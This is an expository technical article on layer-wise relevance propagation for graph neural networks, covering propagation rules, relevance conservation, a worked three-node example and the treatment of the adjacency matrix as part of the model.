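# Layer-wise relevance propagation for graph neural networks: propagation rules, conservation and the adjacency matrix

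## Graph networks, relevance scores and the question of where the graph belongs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a technique for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the network's output, such as a score for "this molecule is toxic", and works backwards, dividing that number among the neurons of each layer in turn until every input has a share, called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for image classifiers. There the inputs are pixels, and a heatmap can display their relevance. They tested LRP on photographs, handwritten digits and a large pre-trained image network.

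Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule, a set of papers that cite one another, or the proteins in a cell. Researchers began applying LRP to these networks around 2019. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) applied it to a classifier that combines gene activity with a map of protein interactions, to look for cancer genes. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) extends LRP to graphs that change over time. Moving from images to graphs raises a difficulty that can only be understood by knowing how a graph neural network computes.

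### One layer of a graph network

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each edge joining two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In Cora, one of the citation datasets in Kipf and Welling (2016), *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, the nodes are 2,708 documents and the edges are 5,429 citation links. The adjacency matrix A records the edges in a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. If edges vary in strength, the entries can be other numbers. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features. A document's features might indicate which words it contains.

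Most networks alter A before using it. They add self-connections, which are 1s on the diagonal, so that a node's own features count along with those of its neighbours. Many also normalise by degree, the number of connections a node has. Kipf and Welling divide the entry for nodes i and j by the square root of the product of the two degrees, self-connections included. On a path of three nodes, the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, so the middle node's self-connection shrinks from 1 to 1/3 and its link to either neighbour shrinks from 1 to 1/√6 (about 0.41). They included self-connections in the degrees to avoid numerical instability. An earlier version of the formula normalised first and added the self-connections afterwards, which gave a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Multiplying by such a matrix in every layer can make values and gradients explode or vanish.

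The matrix that results from these changes, the one the network actually multiplies by, is the graph matrix Λ, with entries λ_ij.

Kipf and Welling's design is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. A layer takes a matrix H with one row of numbers per node and produces a new one, H′. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, write the layer as two steps:

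aggregate: Z = ΛH

combine: H′ = ReLU(ZW)

In the aggregate step, the network computes for each node a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, with the entries of Λ as the weights. In the combine step, the network multiplies each node's sum by a matrix W of learned weights, which is the same for every node, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Information moves between nodes only in the aggregate step.

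The combine step can be more elaborate. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed that a GCN, which in their description averages over neighbours and then applies a single layer of weights, gives identical results for some simple graphs that differ. Their alternative, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), sums over neighbours and uses a small multilayer network as its combine step. They proved that a GIN with enough layers can separate any two graphs that a classical procedure, the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, can separate, and that no network of this general family can do better. For LRP, the more elaborate combine step only means that relevance has to pass through a few more layers.

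A network usually stacks several of these layers. After one layer, a node's row depends on its immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends this range by one edge. To classify a single node, the network computes the prediction from that node's final row. To classify a whole graph, it needs a readout, a function that merges the final rows of all nodes, typically by summing, averaging or taking the maximum. A small additional network often processes the result. If the last operation turns scores into probabilities, the value to explain is normally the score before that conversion.

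### A three-node example

One small network will serve for all the calculations that follow. Its graph is a path, 1–2–3, so node 2 has two neighbours and the end nodes have one each. Every node has a self-connection, and there is no normalisation, which leaves all entries of Λ at 0 or 1:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

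Each node has two features. The first layer has the weights 2 and −1, one for each feature, so it produces one hidden value per node. The second layer has the single weight 1. There are no biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums). The first layer gives:

| Node | Features | After aggregating | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2·1 − 1·1 = 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 |
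| 3 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 |

All three hidden values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. In the second layer, node 2 combines its own hidden value with those of both neighbours to give 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, which is the output to explain.

### Dividing a value among its inputs

The simplest case is a weighted sum. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, where the obvious measure of an input's contribution is its value times its weight. The hidden value at node 2 is a sum of this kind. Its inputs are the aggregated features 3 and 1, with weights 2 and −1, so the value 5 divides into 6 for the first feature and −1 for the second. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the output, and negative relevance as evidence against it.

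This differs from asking how much the output would change if an input changed a little. That quantity is the input's sensitivity, which one measures with the derivative, and in a linear model the derivative is just the weight. At node 2 the sensitivities are 2 and −1 whatever the inputs are. Raise the first input from 3 to 30 and its contribution goes from 6 to 60, while its sensitivity stays at 2. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the contrast in terms of a car detector. With sensitivity one asks "what makes this image more/less a car?", and with a division of the output one asks what makes it a car at all. Sensitivity scores, which analysts often square, add up to the squared length of the gradient, and that has no fixed relation to the output. (In the example the squares, 4 and 1, happen to add up to 5. They would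 still do so with the input at 30, when the hidden value would be 59.)

On graphs, sensitivity analysis and LRP can assign relevance to different nodes and edges. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on a toy epidemic in which sick people infect their contacts, unless the contact is only virtual or the other person is immune. They asked why one person, node 2, becomes infected. Sensitivity analysis gave node 2 itself high relevance, for the odd but correct reason that it would have ended up sicker if it had started sicker. LRP gave node 2 negative relevance, since it began healthy, and gave positive relevance to its sick neighbour and the real contact between them, which is how most people would explain the infection.

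Sensitivity and LRP measure different things, and which is more useful depends on what one wants to find. Higgins and colleagues compared the two on artificial graphs in which they knew which nodes determined the label, using networks that classified the test graphs perfectly. When a single node determined the label, sensitivity ranked that node first every time, while LRP did so in 70% of cases. When the signal was spread across a pathway of nodes, LRP put 72% of its total absolute score on the right nodes, compared with 46% for sensitivity.

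Neither is a causal effect. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define a causal effect as the change in the prediction when an outside intervention changes a feature. They note that attribution scores can be read this way only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. Relevance describes one computation that the network has already carried out.

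The rule that keeps the books straight is conservation: the relevances in each layer add up to the output being explained. Write f(x) for that output and R for relevance. Then

Σ R (inputs) = … = Σ R (a hidden layer) = … = f(x).

LRP conserves relevance locally. Each neuron divides all of its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and its own relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from above. If this holds at every neuron, the total relevance is the same in every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it, so the total flowing in at one end flows out at the other. In the three-node example, the output 9 is the sum of the hidden values 1, 5 and 3, so the natural division gives the hidden neurons those amounts. The next step would divide each amount among the features below.

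Conservation alone does not determine how to divide a value among its inputs. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and as a warning they gave a deliberately poor one, which splits a value in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. At node 2, where contributions of 6 and −1 produce the hidden value 5, this procedure assigns about 4.29 and 0.71. These also add up to 5, but the second feature, which lowered the value, now appears to have supported it. LRP therefore also needs a propagation rule, a formula that fixes each portion, and several are in use. Exact conservation is itself something of an ideal, since a bias contributes to the output without belonging to any input, and Samek and colleagues accordingly write the total with an "approximately equal" sign.

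### Where the graph belongs

The inputs to an image classifier are clearly the pixels, which enter at the first layer and are then processed using weights fixed by training. Baldassarre and Azizpour observe that an image can also be regarded as a graph, a regular grid with features only on its nodes. But the grid is the same for every image, so there is no need to assign it any relevance.

A graph network has node features at the first layer and the graph at every layer. Schnake and colleagues make this visible by writing the whole network as one nested function, here for two layers with a readout g:

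f = g(H₂(Λ, H₁(Λ, H₀)))

The features H₀ occur once, at the innermost position, and Λ occurs again at each level. One can also unfold the network into an ordinary feed-forward one, as *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) does for a graph of three nodes with self-connections. Each node then appears once per layer, and connections run from layer to layer wherever Λ has a non-zero entry. Each connection carries the product of the lower neuron's activation, a learned weight and an entry of Λ. In an image classifier, it would carry only the product of the activation and the weight. The entry λ_ij multiplies activations just as a weight does, but it comes with the input and differs from one graph to the next.

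The graph can matter a great deal to the output. If we cut both edges in the three-node example and leave the features as they are, node 2 aggregates only its own features, (0, 1). The weighted sum is then −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output falls from 9 to 0. Schnake and colleagues trained a GIN to distinguish two kinds of randomly grown graph in which every node had the same single feature, the number 1. Its accuracy was above 95%, which it could only have reached by using the pattern of connections.

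Published methods differ on whether Λ should receive a share of the output. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues, 2019) treats the matrix as part of the model, like the weights, so the whole output value is assigned to the nodes' features. Baldassarre and Azizpour treat the edges and any features they carry as inputs, so edges receive scores alongside nodes. Schnake and colleagues hold that the graph is the true input and assign relevance to walks, which are sequences of nodes, one per layer, along which information passes from input to output. In the example, node 3's influence through its own hidden value (3, 3, 2) and its influence through node 2's (3, 2, 2) therefore get separate scores.

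## The propagation rules: epsilon, z-plus and gamma

Each step of the calculation needs a propagation rule, whether the scores go to nodes, edges or walks. The common rules differ mainly in how they treat contributions of opposite sign. They are easiest to follow in an ordinary layer without a graph.

### One ordinary layer

Take a neuron b and the neurons a in the layer below that feed it. Write h_a for the activation of neuron a (the number it outputs), w_ab for the weight on the connection from a to b, and c_b for the bias of b. The contribution of a to b, and the weighted sum at b, are

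z_ab = h_a · w_ab

z_b = Σ_a z_ab + c_b

where Σ_a means a sum over all the neurons a. ReLU then gives h_b = max(0, z_b).

The calculation runs from the output downwards, so the relevance R_b of neuron b is already known. R_a←b is the portion of R_b that goes to neuron a. The relevance of a is R_a = Σ_b R_a←b. A rule conserves relevance if the portions of R_b add up to R_b.

ReLU needs no propagation rule of its own. Bach and colleagues observe that once R_b is fixed, the activation function doesn't affect how R_b is divided among the neuron's inputs. A neuron that ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance from that layer. Every hidden neuron with relevance to divide in a ReLU network therefore has a positive z_b. The output normally has no ReLU, so its z_b can be negative.

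The proofs below assume that there are no biases, which are one of several causes of lost relevance in real networks.

### LRP-0 and the epsilon rule

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

R_a←b = (z_ab / z_b) · R_b

Σ_a R_a←b = (Σ_a z_ab / z_b) · R_b = R_b

The second line proves conservation, using the fact that the contributions add up to z_b. For the hidden neuron at node 2 of the three-node example, whose value and relevance are both 5, the rule gives the same shares as before, 6 and −1.

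In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. Suppose R_b = h_b · ∂f/∂h_b, where f is the output. This holds at the output, where the derivative is 1. For an active neuron, h_b = z_b, so h_b and z_b cancel in the LRP-0 formula and leave R_a←b = h_a · w_ab · ∂f/∂h_b. By the chain rule, summing over b gives h_a · ∂f/∂h_a, and the same argument then applies to the layer below.

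LRP-0 can produce very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 6 and −5.9, so its value is 0.1, and its relevance is also 0.1. LRP-0 then assigns relevances of 6 and −5.9 to the neuron's inputs, even though it hardly affects the output.

The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_a←b = z_ab / (z_b + ε · sign(z_b)) · R_b

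Σ_a R_a←b = |z_b| / (|z_b| + ε) · R_b

Here sign(z_b) is 1 if z_b is zero or more, and −1 if it is negative. Bach and colleagues write these as two cases, adding ε in the first and subtracting it in the second. Always adding ε would cause a division by zero when z_b = −ε.

The second line shows that the epsilon rule does not conserve relevance. It loses the fraction ε / (|z_b| + ε), which is tiny for a neuron with a large sum and close to 1 for a neuron with a sum near zero. With ε = 1, the neuron that received 6 and −5.9 keeps only an eleventh of its relevance, and its shares shrink to about 0.55 and −0.54. A neuron with a sum of 100 would keep 99%. On photographs, Bach and colleagues found that a larger ε gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. Their explanation is that neurons with small sums often have contributions that cancel, and that such neurons produce much of the negative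 relevance. They checked this on only a few images.

Published values of ε differ by many orders of magnitude. Baldassarre and Azizpour set it to 10⁻¹⁶, which does little more than prevent division by zero. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in the part of a network that processes questions about pictures. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, ε is 1 in the final layer of a network that classifies tissue images. These values are hard to compare because the effect of ε depends on the size of the sums in each network.

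(The epsilon formula printed by Baldassarre and Azizpour keeps only the positive contributions, unlike the original. This is presumably a misprint. A formula of that kind could not have given negative relevance to the healthy person in their epidemic example, whom the network predicted would fall ill.)

### Z-plus and alpha-beta

The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions altogether. Write z_ab⁺ for the positive part of a contribution, max(0, z_ab), and P_b for the sum of these parts over all a. Then

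R_a←b = (z_ab⁺ / P_b) · R_b

Σ_a R_a←b = (P_b / P_b) · R_b = R_b

An active neuron without a positive bias must have at least one positive contribution, so P_b is never zero where there is relevance to divide. Every fraction z_ab⁺ / P_b is non-negative, so if the output is positive, all relevance below it is non-negative. At node 2, the first feature gets 5 and the second gets 0.

Z-plus is a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each group a fixed weight. With z_ab⁻ = min(0, z_ab) and N_b for the sum of these negative parts, the version in Bach and colleagues is

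R_a←b = (α · z_ab⁺ / P_b + β · z_ab⁻ / N_b) · R_b, with α + β = 1

Σ_a R_a←b = (α + β) · R_b = R_b

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives z-plus.

Both z_ab⁻ and N_b are negative, so their ratio is positive, and β must be negative for inputs that lowered the neuron's value to get negative relevance. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1. Later papers, including work by Samek and colleagues, put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2, β = 1. Using that pair in the original formula makes the shares add up to three times the relevance.

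With α = 2 and β = −1, the shares at node 2 are 10 and −5. The negative total is half the size of the positive total for any neuron with contributions of both signs, whether those contributions are 6 and −1 or 6 and −5.9.

A neuron with no negative contributions needs special treatment, because N_b is then zero and the second term becomes 0/0. If a program drops that term, the neuron passes on α times its relevance, which is twice the correct amount when α = 2. One remedy is to use α = 1 for such neurons. This problem may partly explain why Baldassarre and Azizpour found the rule "quite unstable" with nonzero β when inputs or weights contained zeros. They chose the epsilon rule instead. Zeros are common in graph data because a category such as atom type is usually encoded as a list of 0s with a single 1.

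### Gamma

The gamma rule lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. Samek and colleagues credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, where γ is zero or more, and leaves negative weights as they are. With w_ab⁺ = max(0, w_ab), the strengthened weight and the rule are

v_ab = w_ab + γ · w_ab⁺

R_a←b = h_a · v_ab / (Σ_a h_a · v_ab) · R_b

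The denominator is the sum of the numerators, so the shares add up to R_b and the rule conserves relevance. With γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. As γ grows, the negative weights matter less and the shares approach those of z-plus. At node 2 with γ = 1, the contribution of 6 becomes 12, the total is 12 − 1 = 11, and the relevance of 5 splits into 60/11 (about 5.45) and −5/11 (about −0.45).

The gamma rule also reduces the large shares that near-cancellation produces, without losing any relevance. For the neuron that received 6 and −5.9, γ = 1 makes the denominator 12 − 5.9 = 6.1. The shares are now about 0.20 and −0.10, which still add up to 0.1.

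Each of these proofs concerns a single neuron, so different layers can use different rules. Schnake and colleagues, for instance, used γ = 2 in the first layer of their graph isomorphism network and γ = 1 in the second.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

It is easy to invent a rule that conserves relevance, so preferring z-plus to the alternatives requires a further reason. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) offers one that starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope there times the distance from the reference point to the actual input. If the function is zero at the reference point (a "root"), only the slope terms remain, one for each input, and these serve as the inputs' shares of the relevance.

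This works poorly for a whole deep network because good roots are hard to find and the expansion leaves out terms that involve several inputs at once. Montavon and colleagues tried it on networks that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Expanding at the nearest root lost a large fraction of the relevance. Their alternative, deep Taylor decomposition, expands each neuron separately. An active ReLU neuron is a weighted sum, so its expansion leaves nothing out.

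To get the z-plus rule, we choose the root by lowering only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero. Node 2's hidden value is 2x − y, where x and y are its aggregated features, here 3 and 1, so we lower x from 3 to 0.5. The slope for x is 2 and the distance is 2.5, so x receives a relevance of 5, and y receives 0 because it has not moved. Such a root always exists if the activations are non-negative and the bias is zero or negative, because setting every input with a positive weight to zero leaves a sum that cannot be positive.

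Other reference points yield other rules, as Samek and colleagues explain. For node 2 they work out as follows:

| Rule | Reference point (x, y) | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 6 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1/2, 1/6) | 5 | −0.83 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (3/11, 6/11) | 5.45 | −0.45 |
| Z-plus | (1/2, 1) | 5 | 0 |

The reference point for the epsilon rule is not a root, because the hidden value there is 2 · 1/2 − 1/6 = 5/6. The rule absorbs exactly this much relevance. The alpha-beta rule has no corresponding reference point except when it reduces to z-plus.

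Deep Taylor decomposition is a weaker justification for z-plus than it may look. Montavon and colleagues formally require the scores to conserve relevance and never be negative, but they note that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or giving everything to the first pixel, would also meet this requirement. The justification therefore depends on the choice of root, and the z-plus root is not the closest one. For node 2, the closest root is (1, 2), at a distance of about 2.24, against 2.5 for the z-plus root. Below the top layers, the method also approximates a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, although this "constant" depends somewhat on the other activations. Deep Taylor decomposition does give z-plus a coherent interpretation, but it does the same for LRP-0 and gamma.

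### When input features are negative

Papers usually write the positive part of a contribution as h_a · w_ab⁺, which is correct when activations are non-negative, as they always are after a ReLU. Input features, however, may be negative. A feature of −2 with a weight of −3 contributes +6 to the neuron, but this formula would count it as 0. A feature of −2 with a weight of 3 would count as −6, which could make the denominator zero or negative. The gamma rule also assumes non-negative inputs, while LRP-0 and epsilon work with either sign.

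Montavon and colleagues derived two rules for the first layer. If inputs can take any value, they move to the closest root, and the shares depend only on the squared weights:

R_a←b = w_ab² / (Σ_a w_ab²) · R_b

This is the w² rule. If each input has a known lower limit l_a (zero or less) and upper limit u_a (zero or more), as pixels do, they use the z^B rule, which replaces the squared weight with

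q_ab = (h_a − l_a) · w_ab⁺ + (h_a − u_a) · w_ab⁻

where w_ab⁻ = min(0, w_ab). Neither term of q_ab can be negative. Both rules conserve relevance, again because the denominator is the sum of the numerators, and both keep it non-negative.

The problem arises in practice with text. In the sentence classifier of Schwarzenberg and colleagues, each node is a word whose features are a word vector, a list of numbers that can be positive or negative. They used z-plus in the upper layers and a special rule from the deep Taylor work in the first layer, but they do not say which rule.

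The w² rule ignores the feature's own value, so a feature of 0 gets as much relevance as a feature of 10 if their weights are equal. Under LRP-0, a feature of 0 contributes nothing and gets no relevance. This can also be a problem. If 0 stands for "healthy" and 1 for "sick", the fact that someone is healthy can never receive relevance. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore coded their yes-or-no features as 1 and −1 to help relevance reach the inputs.

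### The rules in a graph layer

In a graph layer every neuron belongs to a node. Let a be a feature of node j and b a hidden neuron of node i. The feature passes through the graph matrix on its way up, so its contribution is

λ_ij · h_ja · w_ab

and the rule becomes

R_ja←ib = λ_ij · h_ja · v_ab / S_ib · R_ib

where S_ib is the sum of λ_ij · h_ja · v_ab over all nodes j and all features a. For LRP-0, v_ab is the weight w_ab. For z-plus it is w_ab⁺, and for gamma it is w_ab + γ · w_ab⁺. The epsilon rule uses w_ab and adds ε · sign(S_ib) to the denominator. All the proofs carry over, since the only change is that λ_ij · w_ab now does the job of the weight. To get the score of node j, add up its portions over all receiving nodes i, all hidden neurons b and, at the input, all features a.

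Schnake and colleagues give the gamma version of this formula for graph convolutional networks. For spectral networks, which use several graph matrices at once, they increase the product of λ and w where it is positive, rather than w alone. This also handles any negative entries in the matrices.

If no edge connects nodes i and j, λ_ij is zero and no relevance passes between them. Under every rule except epsilon, multiplying every entry of Λ by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, because the number cancels. Halving Λ in the three-node example reduces the output from 9 to 2.25, so the epsilon rule with ε = 1 would absorb 31% of the relevance at the first step down, instead of 10%. Normalising the graph matrix can therefore change how much relevance the epsilon rule loses, even if ε stays the same.

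One can also send relevance back through the aggregate step and the combine step separately. The aggregated feature a of node i is Z_ia = Σ_j λ_ij · h_ja, and the share of it that belongs to node j is

λ_ij · h_ja / Z_ia

This holds for LRP-0, gamma and z-plus alike, provided that the activations and the entries of Λ are non-negative. All contributions are then zero or positive. Z-plus has nothing to discard, and gamma multiplies every term by 1 + γ, which cancels. The rules can only disagree in the combine step, where the learned weights w_ab may be negative. Multiplying the shares from the two steps gives the one-step formula again:

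(Z_ia · v_ab / S_ib) · (λ_ij · h_ja / Z_ia) = λ_ij · h_ja · v_ab / S_ib

This is why Schnake and colleagues' rule for graph isomorphism networks uses γ only in the small network that does the combining, not in the aggregate step.

The alpha-beta and epsilon rules need more care. With α = 2, many neurons in the aggregate step have no negative contributions, so a program without the special case for them would double the relevance there. The epsilon rule can absorb relevance in each of the two steps, so the result differs from the one-step formula unless ε is zero in the aggregate step.

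The two conditions usually hold above the first layer. ReLU makes the activations non-negative, and the normalisation of Kipf and Welling divides non-negative entries by positive numbers. In the first layer, though, neighbours with features of 1 and −1 can cancel in the sum, and then the rules differ in the aggregate step as well. Schwarzenberg and colleagues avoided negative values there by applying ReLU before aggregating instead of after, which slightly changes the network.

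### The three-node example, backwards

In the second layer, all three contributions to the output of 9 are positive, so LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all give nodes 1, 2 and 3 hidden relevances of 1, 5 and 3.

In the first layer, node 1's features (1, 0) contribute 2 to its own hidden value and 2 to node 2's. Node 2's features (0, 1) contribute −1 to all three hidden values. Node 3's features (2, 0) contribute 4 to node 2's hidden value and 4 to its own. Since each hidden relevance equals the hidden value, the LRP-0 shares are the contributions themselves:

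| Hidden neuron at | Relevance | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Node 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Node 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | −3 | 8 |

The bottom row holds the node scores. Gradient × input gives the same result. Raising node 3's first feature by 1 raises two hidden values by 2 each, so the derivative is 4, and multiplying it by the feature's value of 2 gives 8.

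The z-plus rule drops the contributions of −1. The hidden neuron at node 1 therefore passes all of its relevance of 1 to node 1, and the one at node 3 passes all of its relevance of 3 to node 3. The one at node 2 splits its relevance of 5 in the ratio 2 to 4, passing 5/3 to node 1 and 10/3 to node 3. The scores for nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 8/3, 0 and 19/3.

With γ = 1, the gamma rule doubles the positive contributions. The hidden neuron at node 1 divides its relevance in the ratio 4 to −1, the one at node 2 in the ratio 4 to −1 to 8, and the one at node 3 in the ratio −1 to 8. Node 1 gets 4/3 + 20/11, or about 3.15, node 2 gets about −1.22, and node 3 gets about 7.06.

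| Rule | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 8 | 9 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.15 | −1.22 | 7.06 | 9 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | 2.74 | −0.19 | 6.45 | 9 |
| Z-plus | 2.67 | 0 | 6.33 | 9 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 5.33 | −9 | 12.67 | 9 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.4 | −1.875 | 5.7 | 6.225 |

(The sums use unrounded scores. The alpha-beta row uses α = 1 in the second layer, where there are no negative contributions.)

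Every rule in the table ranks node 3 first and node 2 last, but node 2's score ranges from −9 to 0 even though the network, input and output are the same. A negative score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

The w² rule would change the order. No feature in the example is negative, so the rule is not needed, but applying it with λ_ij · w_ab as the weight gives scores of about 2.17, 3.67 and 3.17. Node 2 now comes first, although its only non-zero feature lowered every hidden value, because the rule does not use the feature values and node 2 feeds more hidden neurons than the end nodes do.

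The epsilon scores sum to 2.775 less than 9. At the output, the denominator is 10 instead of 9, so the hidden relevances are 0.9, 4.5 and 2.7, and 0.9 is lost. In the first layer, the denominators are 2, 6 and 4 instead of 1, 5 and 3, and another 1.875 is lost. Node 1's hidden neuron, which has the smallest sum, loses half its relevance, while node 2's loses a sixth. The value ε = 1 is far too large for a network with numbers this small and is used here only to make the loss visible. With ε = 0.01, the loss would be about 0.04.

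## View one: the adjacency matrix is part of the model

After training, the graph matrix Λ and the learned weights are both fixed numbers that multiply activations. The simplest way to handle the graph is therefore to treat Λ as one of the weights, run LRP as on any other network, and attribute the whole output to the node features.

Treating the adjacency matrix Λ as part of the model lets the propagation rules and their conservation proofs carry over unchanged. Schwarzenberg and colleagues chose this view because, if Λ counts as an input, one could argue that it deserves a share of the relevance, and conservation then becomes hard to achieve.

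The data can also give reasons to treat the adjacency matrix as part of the model. Sometimes every input has the same graph. In *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021) place each patient's gene activity on one network of protein interactions. Patients can't be distinguished by that network, just as photographs can't be distinguished by a pixel grid they share. In other cases the analyst chooses the rule that creates the edges. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) turn microscope images of breast tissue into graphs by linking each cell nucleus to its five nearest neighbours and dropping any link longer than 50 pixels. They argue that nuclei mean more to a pathologist than edges that come from a rule of thumb. A relevance score for such an edge would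 partly reflect the choice of five neighbours.

### Splitting the layer in two

Schwarzenberg and colleagues worked with sentences from medical abstracts. In their graphs, the nodes are words and the edges are grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They obtained the links from an automatic parser and discarded the link types.

During training, the network receives the matrix and the word features together, in batches. For the explanation, they take one sentence at a time and build an ordinary fully connected layer with the entries of Λ as its weights. A graph layer then consists of two sublayers:

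feature sublayer: P = HW

adjacency sublayer: H′ = ΛP

The aggregate step and the multiplication by W can come in either order as long as ReLU comes after both, since (ΛH)W = Λ(HW). Descriptions usually put the aggregate step first.

The trouble is that P can contain negative numbers, and the form of z-plus they use works only for non-negative inputs. They therefore apply ReLU early, between the two sublayers:

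H′ = Λ · ReLU(HW)

For a network of two layers, the change looks like this:

original: ReLU(Λ · ReLU(Λ H₀ W₁) W₂)

reordered: Λ · ReLU(Λ · ReLU(H₀ W₁) W₂)

Both versions multiply by Λ twice, so information travels equally far in both. In the second version, one Λ has moved from inside the first ReLU to outside the last ReLU.

That is enough to change the function. In the three-node example, the first reordered layer gives:

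| Node | Features | After the weights | After ReLU | After aggregating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second layer has a weight of 1, so node 2 adds up 2, 6 and 4 and the output is 12, compared with 9 in the original network. The outputs differ by 3 because node 2's contribution of −1 reaches all three hidden neurons in the original network, while here ReLU removes it before it reaches any of them. A node in a reordered network can pass only zeros and positive numbers to its neighbours, although the next layer's weights can still make their contributions to the output negative.

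One therefore can't train a network in the usual form and then reorder it for the explanation. Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained theirs in the reordered form.

The reordering is also avoidable. They acknowledge that it should be possible to aggregate first and apply the weights second, and z-plus worked on the original three-node network without any early ReLU.

### Relevance at each layer and along each edge

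In the adjacency sublayer, relevance divides among the nodes as it does in the aggregate step of the usual network. The feature sublayer is an ordinary layer and uses the ordinary propagation rule.

Most users of LRP look only at the scores that reach the input. In an image network the hidden layers are hard to display, because their neurons no longer correspond to pixels. A graph network keeps the same nodes in every layer, so Schwarzenberg and colleagues store the relevance each time they have passed a feature sublayer, add it up over the features of each node, and draw it on the graph. For the reordered example this gives:

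| Stage | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Hidden layer | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Input | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all give these same scores because no active neuron has a negative contribution. Node 2 scored −3 under LRP-0 in the original network. It now scores 0 because the network itself no longer uses the evidence against the output.

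They also compute a relevance for each edge, which they define as the amount that the edge carried from one layer to the next:

| From → to | First layer | Second layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 → 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 → 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 → 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 24 |

(The arrows follow the forward computation. The connections from node 2 to nodes 1 and 3 carry nothing.)

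The relevance passing through the edges in each layer sums to the whole output, and none of it stays on the edges. Adding edge scores to node scores would count the same relevance twice. This kind of edge score is therefore compatible with the view that only node features receive relevance.

### The sentence classifier

Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained their classifier on 20,000 abstracts from the medical database PubMed to label each sentence, without seeing the others, as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. The network had two graph layers, a readout that took the maximum of each feature over all words, and one final layer that produced the class scores.

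They designed several other parts of the network with LRP in mind. No layer had biases, and after every training step they set any negative weights in the final layer to zero, so that no class score could be negative. The classifier reached a weighted F1 score of 0.822 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They report no score for the same classifier without the early ReLU and the clamped weights, so it is hard to know how much these choices reduced accuracy, if at all.

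One of their examples is a sentence about the randomization of 116 patients, which the network correctly labelled as a result. Most of the relevance came from the words "total", "patients" and "116", and the layer-by-layer results show it gathering at "116" in two steps. The word "patients" mattered more after the first layer mixed it with "total". The phrase "were randomized" also gained relevance after the first layer, while "of patients" stayed low. They point out that spreading the final layer's relevance over the graph using the adjacency matrix alone would have given such phrases a share that the activations do not support.

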